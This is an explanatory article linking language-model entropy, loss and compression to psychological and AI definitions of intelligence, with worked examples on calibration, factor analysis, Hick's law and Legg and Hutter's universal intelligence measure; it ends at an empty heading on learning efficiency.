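# Predictive entropy, compression and the definition of intelligence in AI systems

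## What are predictive entropy, loss and compression in a language model?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. Researchers can therefore use information theory, the mathematics of messages and codes that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to measure in bits how uncertain a model is and how well it predicts. Some researchers also treat these measures as a gauge of intelligence. Shim (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, builds a "Cognitive Profile" of a model from how its uncertainty shrinks as the context grows. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compare models by how few bits each would need to store a text. Critics reply that these measures only correlate with ability,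 or that "intelligence" has no settled meaning and so can't be measured by a number.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up predictive entropy and cross-entropy loss, which have similar names and nearly identical formulas. One can rise while the other falls.

### From tokens to bits

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Shim gives a typical vocabulary size of about 128,256 tokens. Given some text as context, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, written q below. To generate text, software picks one token according to q, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

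Surprisal measures how unexpected a single token y is under that distribution:

surprisal of y = −log₂ q(y)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives values for a model predicting a string of numbers. A number with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, one with probability 0.00028 has 11.8 bits, and one with probability 0.97 has 0.04 bits.

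Predictive entropy is the average surprisal over the whole vocabulary, with q itself supplying the weights:

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log₂ q(y)

Predictive entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token and highest, at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of the size above, when every token is equally likely. Shim measured the predictive entropy of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on the opening of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. It averaged 11.2 bits after three tokens of context and 0.2 bits after 600. These values don't depend on which word Joyce wrote next.

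Cross-entropy loss is also an average of surprisals, but only of the tokens that actually occur. Over a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Lower is better, and a model's basic training consists of adjusting its parameters to bring L down. (Software often uses natural logarithms, which rescales L by a constant and changes nothing else.) Perplexity expresses the same loss as a number of choices:

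perplexity = 2^L

So a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same as for a blind guess among eight equally likely options.

Loss per token is a poor basis for comparing models that cut text up differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens at 3 bits each, and another splits it into 200 tokens at 3.5 bits each. The second has the higher loss per token, yet its total is 700 bits against 750, so it predicts the passage better. Huang and colleagues therefore use bits per character (BPC), which divides the total surprisal of a text X by its length T in characters:

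BPC = −log₂ q(X) / T

They also gave every model the same context length, 1,900 tokens, because a longer context makes the next token easier to predict.

### Why the loss does not fall to zero

No model could predict every word of a novel, since the author could have written something else. Let p stand for the true distribution of the next token, the one that an ideal predictor would give. It is an idealisation, and nobody can observe it directly. The loss that a model will incur on average is then

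H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

For each token, −log₂ q(y) equals −log₂ p(y) + log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]. Averaging both sides with the weights p gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

H(p) is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is, so improving the model cannot reduce it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to separate the uncertainty in the data from the uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge.

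Since H(p) is unknown, we can't tell from a loss of 2 bits alone how much of it is due to the model's error. But H(p) is the same for two models given the same context, so the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their divergences.

### A more certain model that predicts worse

For example, a context might have three possible next tokens, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Model A assigns these same probabilities. Model B assigns 0.9 to the first token and 0.05 to each of the others. Model C assigns 1/3 to each token.

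| Model | Probabilities | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected loss (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| C | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.08 |

Under Model B, the first token has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and each of the others 4.32. The model's predictive entropy is the average of these weighted by its own probabilities, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 4.32, or about 0.57 bits. Its loss is the average weighted by the true probabilities, 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 4.32, or about 2.24 bits. Model B is by far the most certain of the three models but has the highest loss. Its perplexity is 4.7, against 2.8 for Model A, even though only three tokens are possible.

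A test that counted only first guesses would miss this, because A and B rank the same token first and would both be right half the time. Model C shows that a model's entropy and loss can be equal even when its probabilities are wrong.

### When the two quantities agree

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes predictive entropy as a subjective expected loss, meaning the average loss the model would incur if its own probabilities were true. It equals the actual average loss when the model is calibrated, which means its probabilities can be taken at face value. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier, which should be right on 80% of the inputs for which it is 80% confident.

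Strong calibration applies to the whole distribution. Across all the occasions when a model outputs a particular distribution q, each token y must occur with frequency q(y). The two averages then have the same weights, so average loss equals average predictive entropy. More generally, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that a classifier's loss is its calibration error plus the average entropy that remains once its probabilities have been corrected. When the calibration error is zero, the loss equals that entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly study calibration of the top choice alone, a weaker condition that does not guarantee that loss and entropy are equal.

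A calibrated predictor can still predict poorly. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an entropy and a loss of 0.88 bits a day. A better informed forecaster might announce 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest, with rain occurring at those rates, which would lower both entropy and loss to 0.73 bits. Among strongly calibrated predictors of the same events, lower entropy therefore means better prediction. This inference fails for Model B, because the token it gives a 90% probability appears only half the time.

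Whether real models meet the condition depends partly on their training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, base models are typically calibrated on the next token. The explanation they propose for calibration in general is that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and training on loss tends to find such corrections.

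Post-training pursues other goals, and earlier studies found that it harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that those studies tested post-trained models only in a chat format, so the format might also have contributed to the harm.

A language model's predictive entropy can rise as it continues its own text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared the entropy of generated words with the model's estimate for real language and found that the entropy of the generated words rose as the text grew longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, made the same comparison with four families of models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. The base models'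 loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly on human text, while their predictive entropy on their own text started near that level and rose. Errors probably accumulate because each odd token the model generates becomes part of the context, so the model makes its next prediction from text unlike anything in its training data.

The problem was almost as bad in larger models on prose, but less severe on code. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced entropy but increased the loss on human text. Both changes are in the direction of Model B, so a drop in entropy after post-training doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts better.

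### Uncertainty in the text and in the model

Even a correct entropy figure does not show why a model is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that no further information about the data can remove. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with the toss of a fair coin, for which the best possible forecast stays at 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A model that has never come across the date of a minor treaty might split its probability evenly between two years, which gives a predictive entropy of 1 bit, the same as for the coin.

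Uncertainty about wording also adds to the entropy. A model asked for the capital of France might begin its answer with "Paris", "It's" or "The", which spreads out the next-token distribution even though the answer is not in doubt. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) makes the general point that predictive entropy does not account for what tokens mean or separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The divergence D(p‖q) depends on the true distribution p, which q alone does not reveal, so equating it with epistemic uncertainty is too simple. Model B shows that a model can have a small entropy and still have a large divergence. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse for the ways researchers use it. They treat a model's uncertainty, its predictive performance and the spread in the data as separate quantities,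 and hold that only a check against outside data can show whether a model deserves trust.

### From prediction to compression

Lossless compression stores data in fewer bits and allows the original to be recovered exactly. Arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a lossless compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's part, divides that part in the same way for the next token, and repeats this to the end of the text. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole sequence.

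With Model A's probabilities, the first token gets the interval from 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.75, and the third 0.75 to 1. Suppose the text is the second token followed by the first, and the same probabilities apply at both steps. The encoder narrows the interval to 0.5–0.75 and then to 0.5–0.625, which contains exactly the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.100. The code is therefore 100, and its three-bit length equals the text's total surprisal (2 + 1). To decode it, a computer runs the same model, rebuilds the same intervals and identifies the token at each step. Model B would assign this text a surprisal of about 4.5 bits.

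*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows that for longer texts the code comes within a bit or two of the total surprisal, so minimising cross-entropy loss is the same task as minimising code length. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that the compression rate can be calculated from the loss alone, without running the encoder. It can't be reliably calculated from predictive entropy, because a confident model with wrong probabilities has low predictive entropy but produces long codes.

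The decoder needs a copy of the model, and models are large. Delétang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, an ordinary compression program. When they counted the model's parameters as part of the compressed file, the Llama 2 result rose to 1,408.9%, about fourteen times the size of the original. Huang and colleagues leave out the model's size, arguing that it becomes negligible when one model compresses a very large amount of text. That is reasonable for comparing how well models predict, but the model's size matters to anyone who wants the shortest complete description of a particular file.

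The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. One example in Yoran and colleagues contains a run of numbers that starts 110, 113, 116 and continues in steps of three to about 170. Stored one by one at 8 bits each, the numbers take more than 160 bits. An instruction giving the start, the end and the step takes 24 bits in the small programming language that the researchers designed. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

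No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that outputs x, an algorithm would have to know which shorter programs ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide that. The length of any program that outputs x is still an upper limit on K(x), and a language model bundled with a decoder and a compressed copy of x is one such program.

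Anyone who links these measures to intelligence therefore has to say which one they mean. They might claim that a model is more intelligent if it has lower predictive entropy, and so is more certain of what comes next, or if it has lower loss, because it predicts real text better and could store it in fewer bits. The old idea that compression is intelligence is based on the second claim.

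## What do psychologists mean by intelligence, and what do their tests measure?

To check either claim, researchers need an account of intelligence that does not already depend on bits. Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century. Their tests give stable scores that help predict how people do at school and at work, but psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence is. Lancaster University's short reference entry *Intelligence* puts the number of definitions at around 70.

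### Competing definitions

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman tested how finely schoolchildren could tell apart tones, lights and weights, and compared the results with their marks and their teachers' opinions of them. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Spearman concluded that every intellectual task draws on one common ability, now called g, and on an ability specific to that task. He later described g as a kind of mental energy.

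The mass testing of American soldiers in the First World War made intelligence tests famous and started a public argument about them. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) objected that a test score is not like a measurement of length, because people know how to isolate length in soldiers or in bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence in that way.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring gave a more modest account of the scores, writing that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, to stand until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often repeat it as a joke about circular definitions. He thought the tests measured a common factor similar to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and he compared special abilities to the machines that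 put the power to use. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests. Boring thought they had the skill their work needed but had probably taken longer to acquire it.

Taken literally, Boring's definition would mean that no intelligence test could be wrong, and that two tests with different questions measured different intelligences. He avoided these conclusions by relying on the correlations between tests as well as the definition.

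David Wechsler, whose tests are still among the most widely used, defined intelligence as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. According to JoVE, a publisher of educational videos, this broad view led him to test nonverbal as well as verbal abilities. His definition still covers far more than his tests. For example, someone who can rearrange coloured blocks quickly might deal badly with a landlord or a broken boiler.

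Ulric Neisser argued in 1979 that it was a mistake to look for a defining quality of intelligence. He thought we call people intelligent to the degree that they resemble a prototype, an imagined ideal person who reasons well, learns quickly, knows a lot and speaks fluently. His argument extended research on everyday categories to intelligence. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis had taken up Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word refers to need not share any one feature. If Neisser is right, a physicist and a diplomat can be equally intelligent without having much in common, and a test can sample features of the prototype but can't measure a single quantity behind them.

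Robert Sternberg defined intelligence, much as Wechsler did, as mental activity aimed at adapting to, choosing and shaping the real environments that matter in a person's life. But he separated analytical, creative and practical abilities and argued that ordinary tests sample mostly the analytical kind, so g, the factor common to those tests, might be general only within a narrow range of tasks. Culture also affects the choice of tasks. *On Human Intelligence*, a review that cites his work, reports that many cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed, and that some distrust work done very quickly. Defenders of g have replied that scores on tests of Sternberg's three abilities also correlate with one another. That reply weakens the case for three separate abilities, but it doesn't show that the tests cover everything people mean by intelligence.

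### How a general factor comes out of test scores

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. According to *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), it is well established that scores on mental tests all correlate positively, whatever the task or population. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

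Factor analysis searches for a small number of unobserved variables that could reproduce a table of correlations. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

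If a single factor accounts for the whole table, each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

r(i, j) = λᵢ × λⱼ

To find the loading for vocabulary, multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles. The other two loadings cancel, which leaves the square of the one we want:

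λ² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81, so λ = 0.9

Dividing vocabulary's three correlations by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. The two remaining correlations provide a check. Arithmetic and memory should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and puzzles and memory at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and both values match the table.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance, or spread, in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here that share is 81% for vocabulary, 36% for memory and 57.5% on average. The rest is measurement error and ability specific to the test. Arthur Jensen's *Clocking the Mind* (2006) gives the same rule. By that rule, Boring was wrong to take a 60% correlation with an intelligence test to mean that a capacity was 60% intelligence, since the shared variance would be only 36%.

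In real correlation tables, two tests of word knowledge usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g would predict, because both also draw on verbal ability. Analysts therefore add group factors, which cover several related tests, and place g above them. In one of Jensen's worked examples, a test loads 0.8 on its group factor and the group factor loads 0.9 on g, so the test's loading on g is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

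The best-known list of these broad abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Versions differ, but a common one has ten abilities:

- fluid reasoning, used on unfamiliar problems
- comprehension-knowledge, which includes vocabulary and general information
- short-term memory
- long-term storage and retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
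- processing speed, or how fast a person gets through easy, repetitive work
- reaction and decision speed
- quantitative knowledge
- reading and writing

Carroll put general intelligence (g) at the top of the hierarchy of abilities, while Horn thought that only the broad abilities below it were real. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a broad consensus that g is at the top, and adds that long-term predictions are better when they use specific abilities as well as g. Reducing a person's abilities to one number therefore loses information, even for psychologists who accept g.

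### Whether the factor has a single cause

The calculation above shows that one underlying variable could have produced the correlations, but the statistician David Bartholomew pointed out that something else might have produced them. Researchers have proposed brain size, working memory and the speed of neural processing as the physical or mental basis of g. According to van der Maas and colleagues, all of these play a part in intelligence, but none is generally accepted as its single cause.

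Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike proposed an alternative in which there is no general ability. In their account, the mind contains a huge number of small, independent processes, which they called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If vocabulary uses 81% of the bonds, arithmetic 64%, puzzles 49% and memory 36%, then vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 52% of the bonds by chance. If each bond counts equally towards a score, the two tests correlate at √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. This correlation and the other five match the invented table exactly.

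This sampling theory never gained much support. Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should use few bonds and so have a low loading. Some tests that look unrelated also correlate more strongly than tests that look alike. Brain damage can impair one ability and leave others intact, which would be surprising if all abilities drew on the same pool of bonds.

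Van der Maas and colleagues offer another rival explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. In their analogy, ecologists who measured water quality, the number of animals and the variety of plants in many small lakes might find that all the measures correlated and that factor analysis gave a general factor. The ecologists wouldn't need a single underlying cause to explain this, because each part of an ecosystem can support the others. Similarly, a better short-term memory might help a child develop strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

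The model describes the growth of each mental process i with an equation borrowed from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, with the sum taken over every other process j

Here xᵢ is the current level of the process, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on things like the size of the neural system involved. Mᵢⱼ is the help that process i gets from process j. The first term alone gives a curve that rises and levels off at Kᵢ. With the second term included, growth stops at a higher level:

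xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If a person has only two processes, with limits of 10 and 6 and M equal to 0.2 in both directions, the first process settles at 11.67 and the second at 8.33. Someone with a higher limit on only the first process would reach a higher level on both. If the two limits vary independently across people and have the same spread, the final levels correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.38, even though the model includes no common cause.

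Simulations with more processes also produced a positive manifold, even when some processes competed or had no effect on one another. A strong general factor therefore need not correspond to any single quantity in the brain, though the simulations don't establish that human abilities actually develop by mutualism. A mixture of common causes and mutual help is also possible. Scores taken on one occasion can't distinguish these explanations, since different causes can produce the same correlations. Repeated testing of the same children is more informative, because mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in one ability will make faster progress in others. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) later extended the idea to networks of connected abilities.

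### Measuring intelligence in bits

If intelligence did depend on one basic quantity, the speed at which a person processes information was a plausible candidate, and information theory seemed to supply the units. In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick found that people take longer to react when a signal could be any of several, and that the delay grows with the information in the choice. The version that intelligence researchers use is

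reaction time = a + b log₂ n

where n is the number of equally likely signals. One possible signal carries 0 bits, two carry 1 bit, four carry 2 and eight carry 3. These figures are the entropy of the experimenter's task, calculated with the same formula as a language model's predictive entropy. The person contributes the two constants. The intercept a is the time needed simply to notice a signal and move, and the slope b is the extra time for each bit. Someone with a slope of 25 milliseconds per bit would be processing 40 bits per second. In the 1960s Erwin Roth and others asked whether more intelligent people have flatter slopes, and early results suggested that they do.

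Jensen tested the idea on a large scale from the late 1970s. Participants kept a finger on a home button until a light came on, then moved it to the button beside the light, and the apparatus recorded how long they took to lift the finger. *Clocking the Mind* compares three groups of young adults. The 588 university students, with a mean IQ of 120, had a slope of 25 milliseconds per bit. The 324 vocational students, with a mean IQ of 105, had a slope of 35, and the 104 employees of a sheltered workshop, with a mean IQ of 75, had a slope of 96. A further group of 60 adults with severe intellectual disabilities did not follow Hick's law.

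Averages for such different groups can make a relationship look much stronger than it is among individuals. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies of mental speed with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between reaction time and g ranged from −0.22 with one possible signal to −0.40 with eight. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tend to react faster.

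*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports somewhat stronger correlations in 2,196 people from the west of Scotland, in three groups aged about 30, 50 and 69. Each person took a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning, 20 simple reaction trials and 40 trials with four choices. Reasoning scores correlated with simple reaction time at −0.27 to −0.32 and with four-choice reaction time at −0.44 to −0.53, and both correlations were stronger at older ages. The four-choice task therefore shares between 19% and 28% of its variance with the reasoning test. Pooling the three groups strengthened the four-choice correlation to −0.58, mainly because older people were slower and scored lower. After adjusting for age, it was −0.49.

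These correlations are for average reaction times. The slope, which was supposed to isolate the speed of thought, correlates less strongly with IQ. Jensen (1998) acknowledged in *The Suppressed Relationship Between IQ and the Reaction-Time Slope Parameter* that its correlation is typically low and often not statistically significant. The intercept usually correlates more strongly with IQ than the slope does, although in theory it reflects little more than sensing and moving.

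Jensen blamed the way researchers calculate the two numbers. They fit one line to a few averages, so an error in the line's starting point tends to produce the opposite error in its slope. If a person happens to react unusually fast in the one-signal trials, the line starts too low and rises too steeply, and that person appears quick to move but slow to think. Jensen found a larger correlation between slope and IQ when he used methods that reduce this problem.

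Pahud, Rammsayer and Troche give some support to this explanation in *Elucidating the Functional Relationship Between Speed of Information Processing* (2018). They tested 240 young adults with one, two and four choices and used a statistical model to separate the part of reaction time that grows with the number of choices from the part that stays constant. The growing part was related mainly to scores on reasoning tests, such as analogies and number series. The constant part was unrelated to the reasoning scores and only weakly related to a separate set of speed tests. So the original theory may have been partly right, though showing this takes a more elaborate analysis than fitting a line to three or four points.

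Practice may also distort the slope. Experimenters often give the one-signal trials first and the hardest last, so people have had more practice by the time they reach the hard ones. *Procedural effects on performance on the Hick paradigm* found that this order affects the slope. It also found that the slope's correlations with scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, are consistent with differences in how much people gain from practice. Jensen replied that reaction times in general still correlate with IQ in most studies that control for such effects, and that people with lower IQs don't catch up even after thousands of trials.

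There is a more basic problem with treating the slope as a person's speed in bits per second, because it depends heavily on the equipment. The averages from three studies give very different values for groups of young adults:

| Study | What participants did | Time at 0 bits (ms) | Time at 2 bits (ms) | Extra time per bit (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clocking the Mind*, university students | Lifted a finger when a light came on | 295 | 345 | 25 |
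| Pahud and colleagues, ages 17 to 32 | Pressed the key matching a position on screen | 251 | 380 | about 65 |
| Der and Deary, age 30 | Pressed the button matching a digit | 290 | 539 | about 125 |

The participants also differed, but hardly by enough to explain a fivefold range. Matching a digit to a numbered button takes more mental work than responding to a light, though both tasks carry 2 bits when there are four options. The bits measure only how uncertain the signal is, not how hard it is to turn the signal into a response.

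Practical problems also kept reaction times from replacing IQ tests. People had to be tested individually on special apparatus, and no set of reaction tasks could predict outcomes such as school results as well as IQ tests did. Several measures from Hick's task, combined, correlate 0.35 with IQ, or an estimated 0.50 after corrections for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability. The average correlation was 0.61 across four studies, with 702 people in total, that each used six to eight tasks of more varied kinds. The correlation was higher because these tasks sampled more kinds of mental work, as IQ tests do.

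Even the stronger correlations do not show what causes what. Faster processing might let a child take in more and so develop greater intelligence, as Jensen believed, or more intelligent people might find better ways of doing the reaction task. Jensen rejected most versions of the second explanation on experimental grounds. Speed and reasoning could also both depend on a third factor, such as general health.

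### Prediction without an agreed definition

The tests are still useful. The reasoning test that Der and Deary used ranks people in nearly the same order when they retake it a month later, with a correlation of about 0.92, and its scores correlated 0.63 with academic achievement in a group of 90 schoolboys. Neisser and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence*, a review for the American Psychological Association, conclude that intelligence scores are stable over time and moderately predict school results, occupational status and some social outcomes. A college can use such a correlation to judge which applicants are likely to pass a course without deciding whether Spearman or van der Maas is right about g, because both would expect the same scores to predict the same results.

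Nearly all of this evidence concerns differences among people. A modern IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. The average is 100, and a score of 115 is one standard deviation above it, higher than about 84% of the age group. Factor analysis likewise works only on abilities that vary. Everyone who takes a spoken test can understand the instructions, so that ability contributes almost nothing to the correlations, even though it is a large part of what makes human beings intelligent.

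The correlations also depend on who takes the tests. In 1901 Clark Wissler found a correlation of −0.02 between reaction time and the grades of students at Columbia University, and textbooks cited the result for decades as proof that mental speed had nothing to do with intelligence. Jensen points out that the students differed little in ability and that Wissler timed each of them only three times.

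A rat's performance in a maze reflects a special ability along with any common factor, and Boring thought psychologists should not call the maze an intelligence test until they had found the correlations that would justify the name. A language model's score on a human test needs the same kind of evidence, because the correlations that justify treating the test as a measure of intelligence were found in people.

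## How have AI researchers defined intelligence, and why do they disagree?

AI researchers cannot simply adopt the psychologists' tests, because the evidence for those tests comes from people. They need a definition that also fits machines, but have never agreed on one. In his proposal for a 1956 workshop, John McCarthy gave artificial intelligence its name and conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that was described precisely enough. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the proposal did not define intelligence.

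*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two descriptions of what AI researchers were trying to build. Marvin Minsky wanted machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, in a later paraphrase, wanted machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. A program built only to play chess meets Minsky's description but not McCarthy's. Much of the later disagreement is also about whether intelligence is what a system can do or how it gains that ability.

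### Reward across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would cover people, animals and any possible machine. They summed up dozens of informal definitions by calling intelligence "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually learns this and changes its guess.

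The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every computable environment μ

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, which suggests to Legg and Hutter that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent, and their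 weights favour agents that use it.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125.

| | Reward in the 2-bit environment | Reward in the 5-bit environment | Plain average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.153 |

Agent A's score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1. Agent B does better on average but gets a lower score, because reward in the simple environment counts eight times as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to how heavily the full measure weights simple environments. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between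 intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

The definition separates general ability from narrow skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no regularities, although they can only check for some. Similarly, a test of universal intelligence could run an agent in a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on designing such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

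A more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, but even a few bits can change the weights a great deal. If another machine swapped the two complexities in the example, Agent A would score 0.053 and Agent B 0.241, reversing their ranking.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can bring almost any program close to the maximum score, including one that does nothing. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or no reward at all. Some reference machines give this environment a weight of 0.999, so on those machines every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. The measure grew out of Hutter's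 earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but it can score close to the bottom if the two machines differ.

These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple, natural ones would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found an objective way to decide which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective.

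Prediction is less vulnerable to this problem. Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal predictor that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. On any sequence of bits that follows a computable rule, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine adds no more than a constant number of errors. The constant may be large. If the shortest program for a sequence is over 1,000 bits long, the bound allows 1,000 mistakes. Prediction is less vulnerable because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent learns where an action leads only by trying it. If the agent's starting assumptions make an action look disastrous, it may never try it.

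José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test comes close to defining intelligence as prediction. The person or program taking it has to supply the missing letter in sequences that each have one clearly simplest explanation. After a, d, g, j comes m. In the harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, the answer is g, because the odd places run backwards through the alphabet while the even places skip forward two letters at a time. Legg and Hutter praise the C-Test as a formal definition that produced a usable test, but they prefer their own measure because, they argue, success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

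### Efficiency in learning

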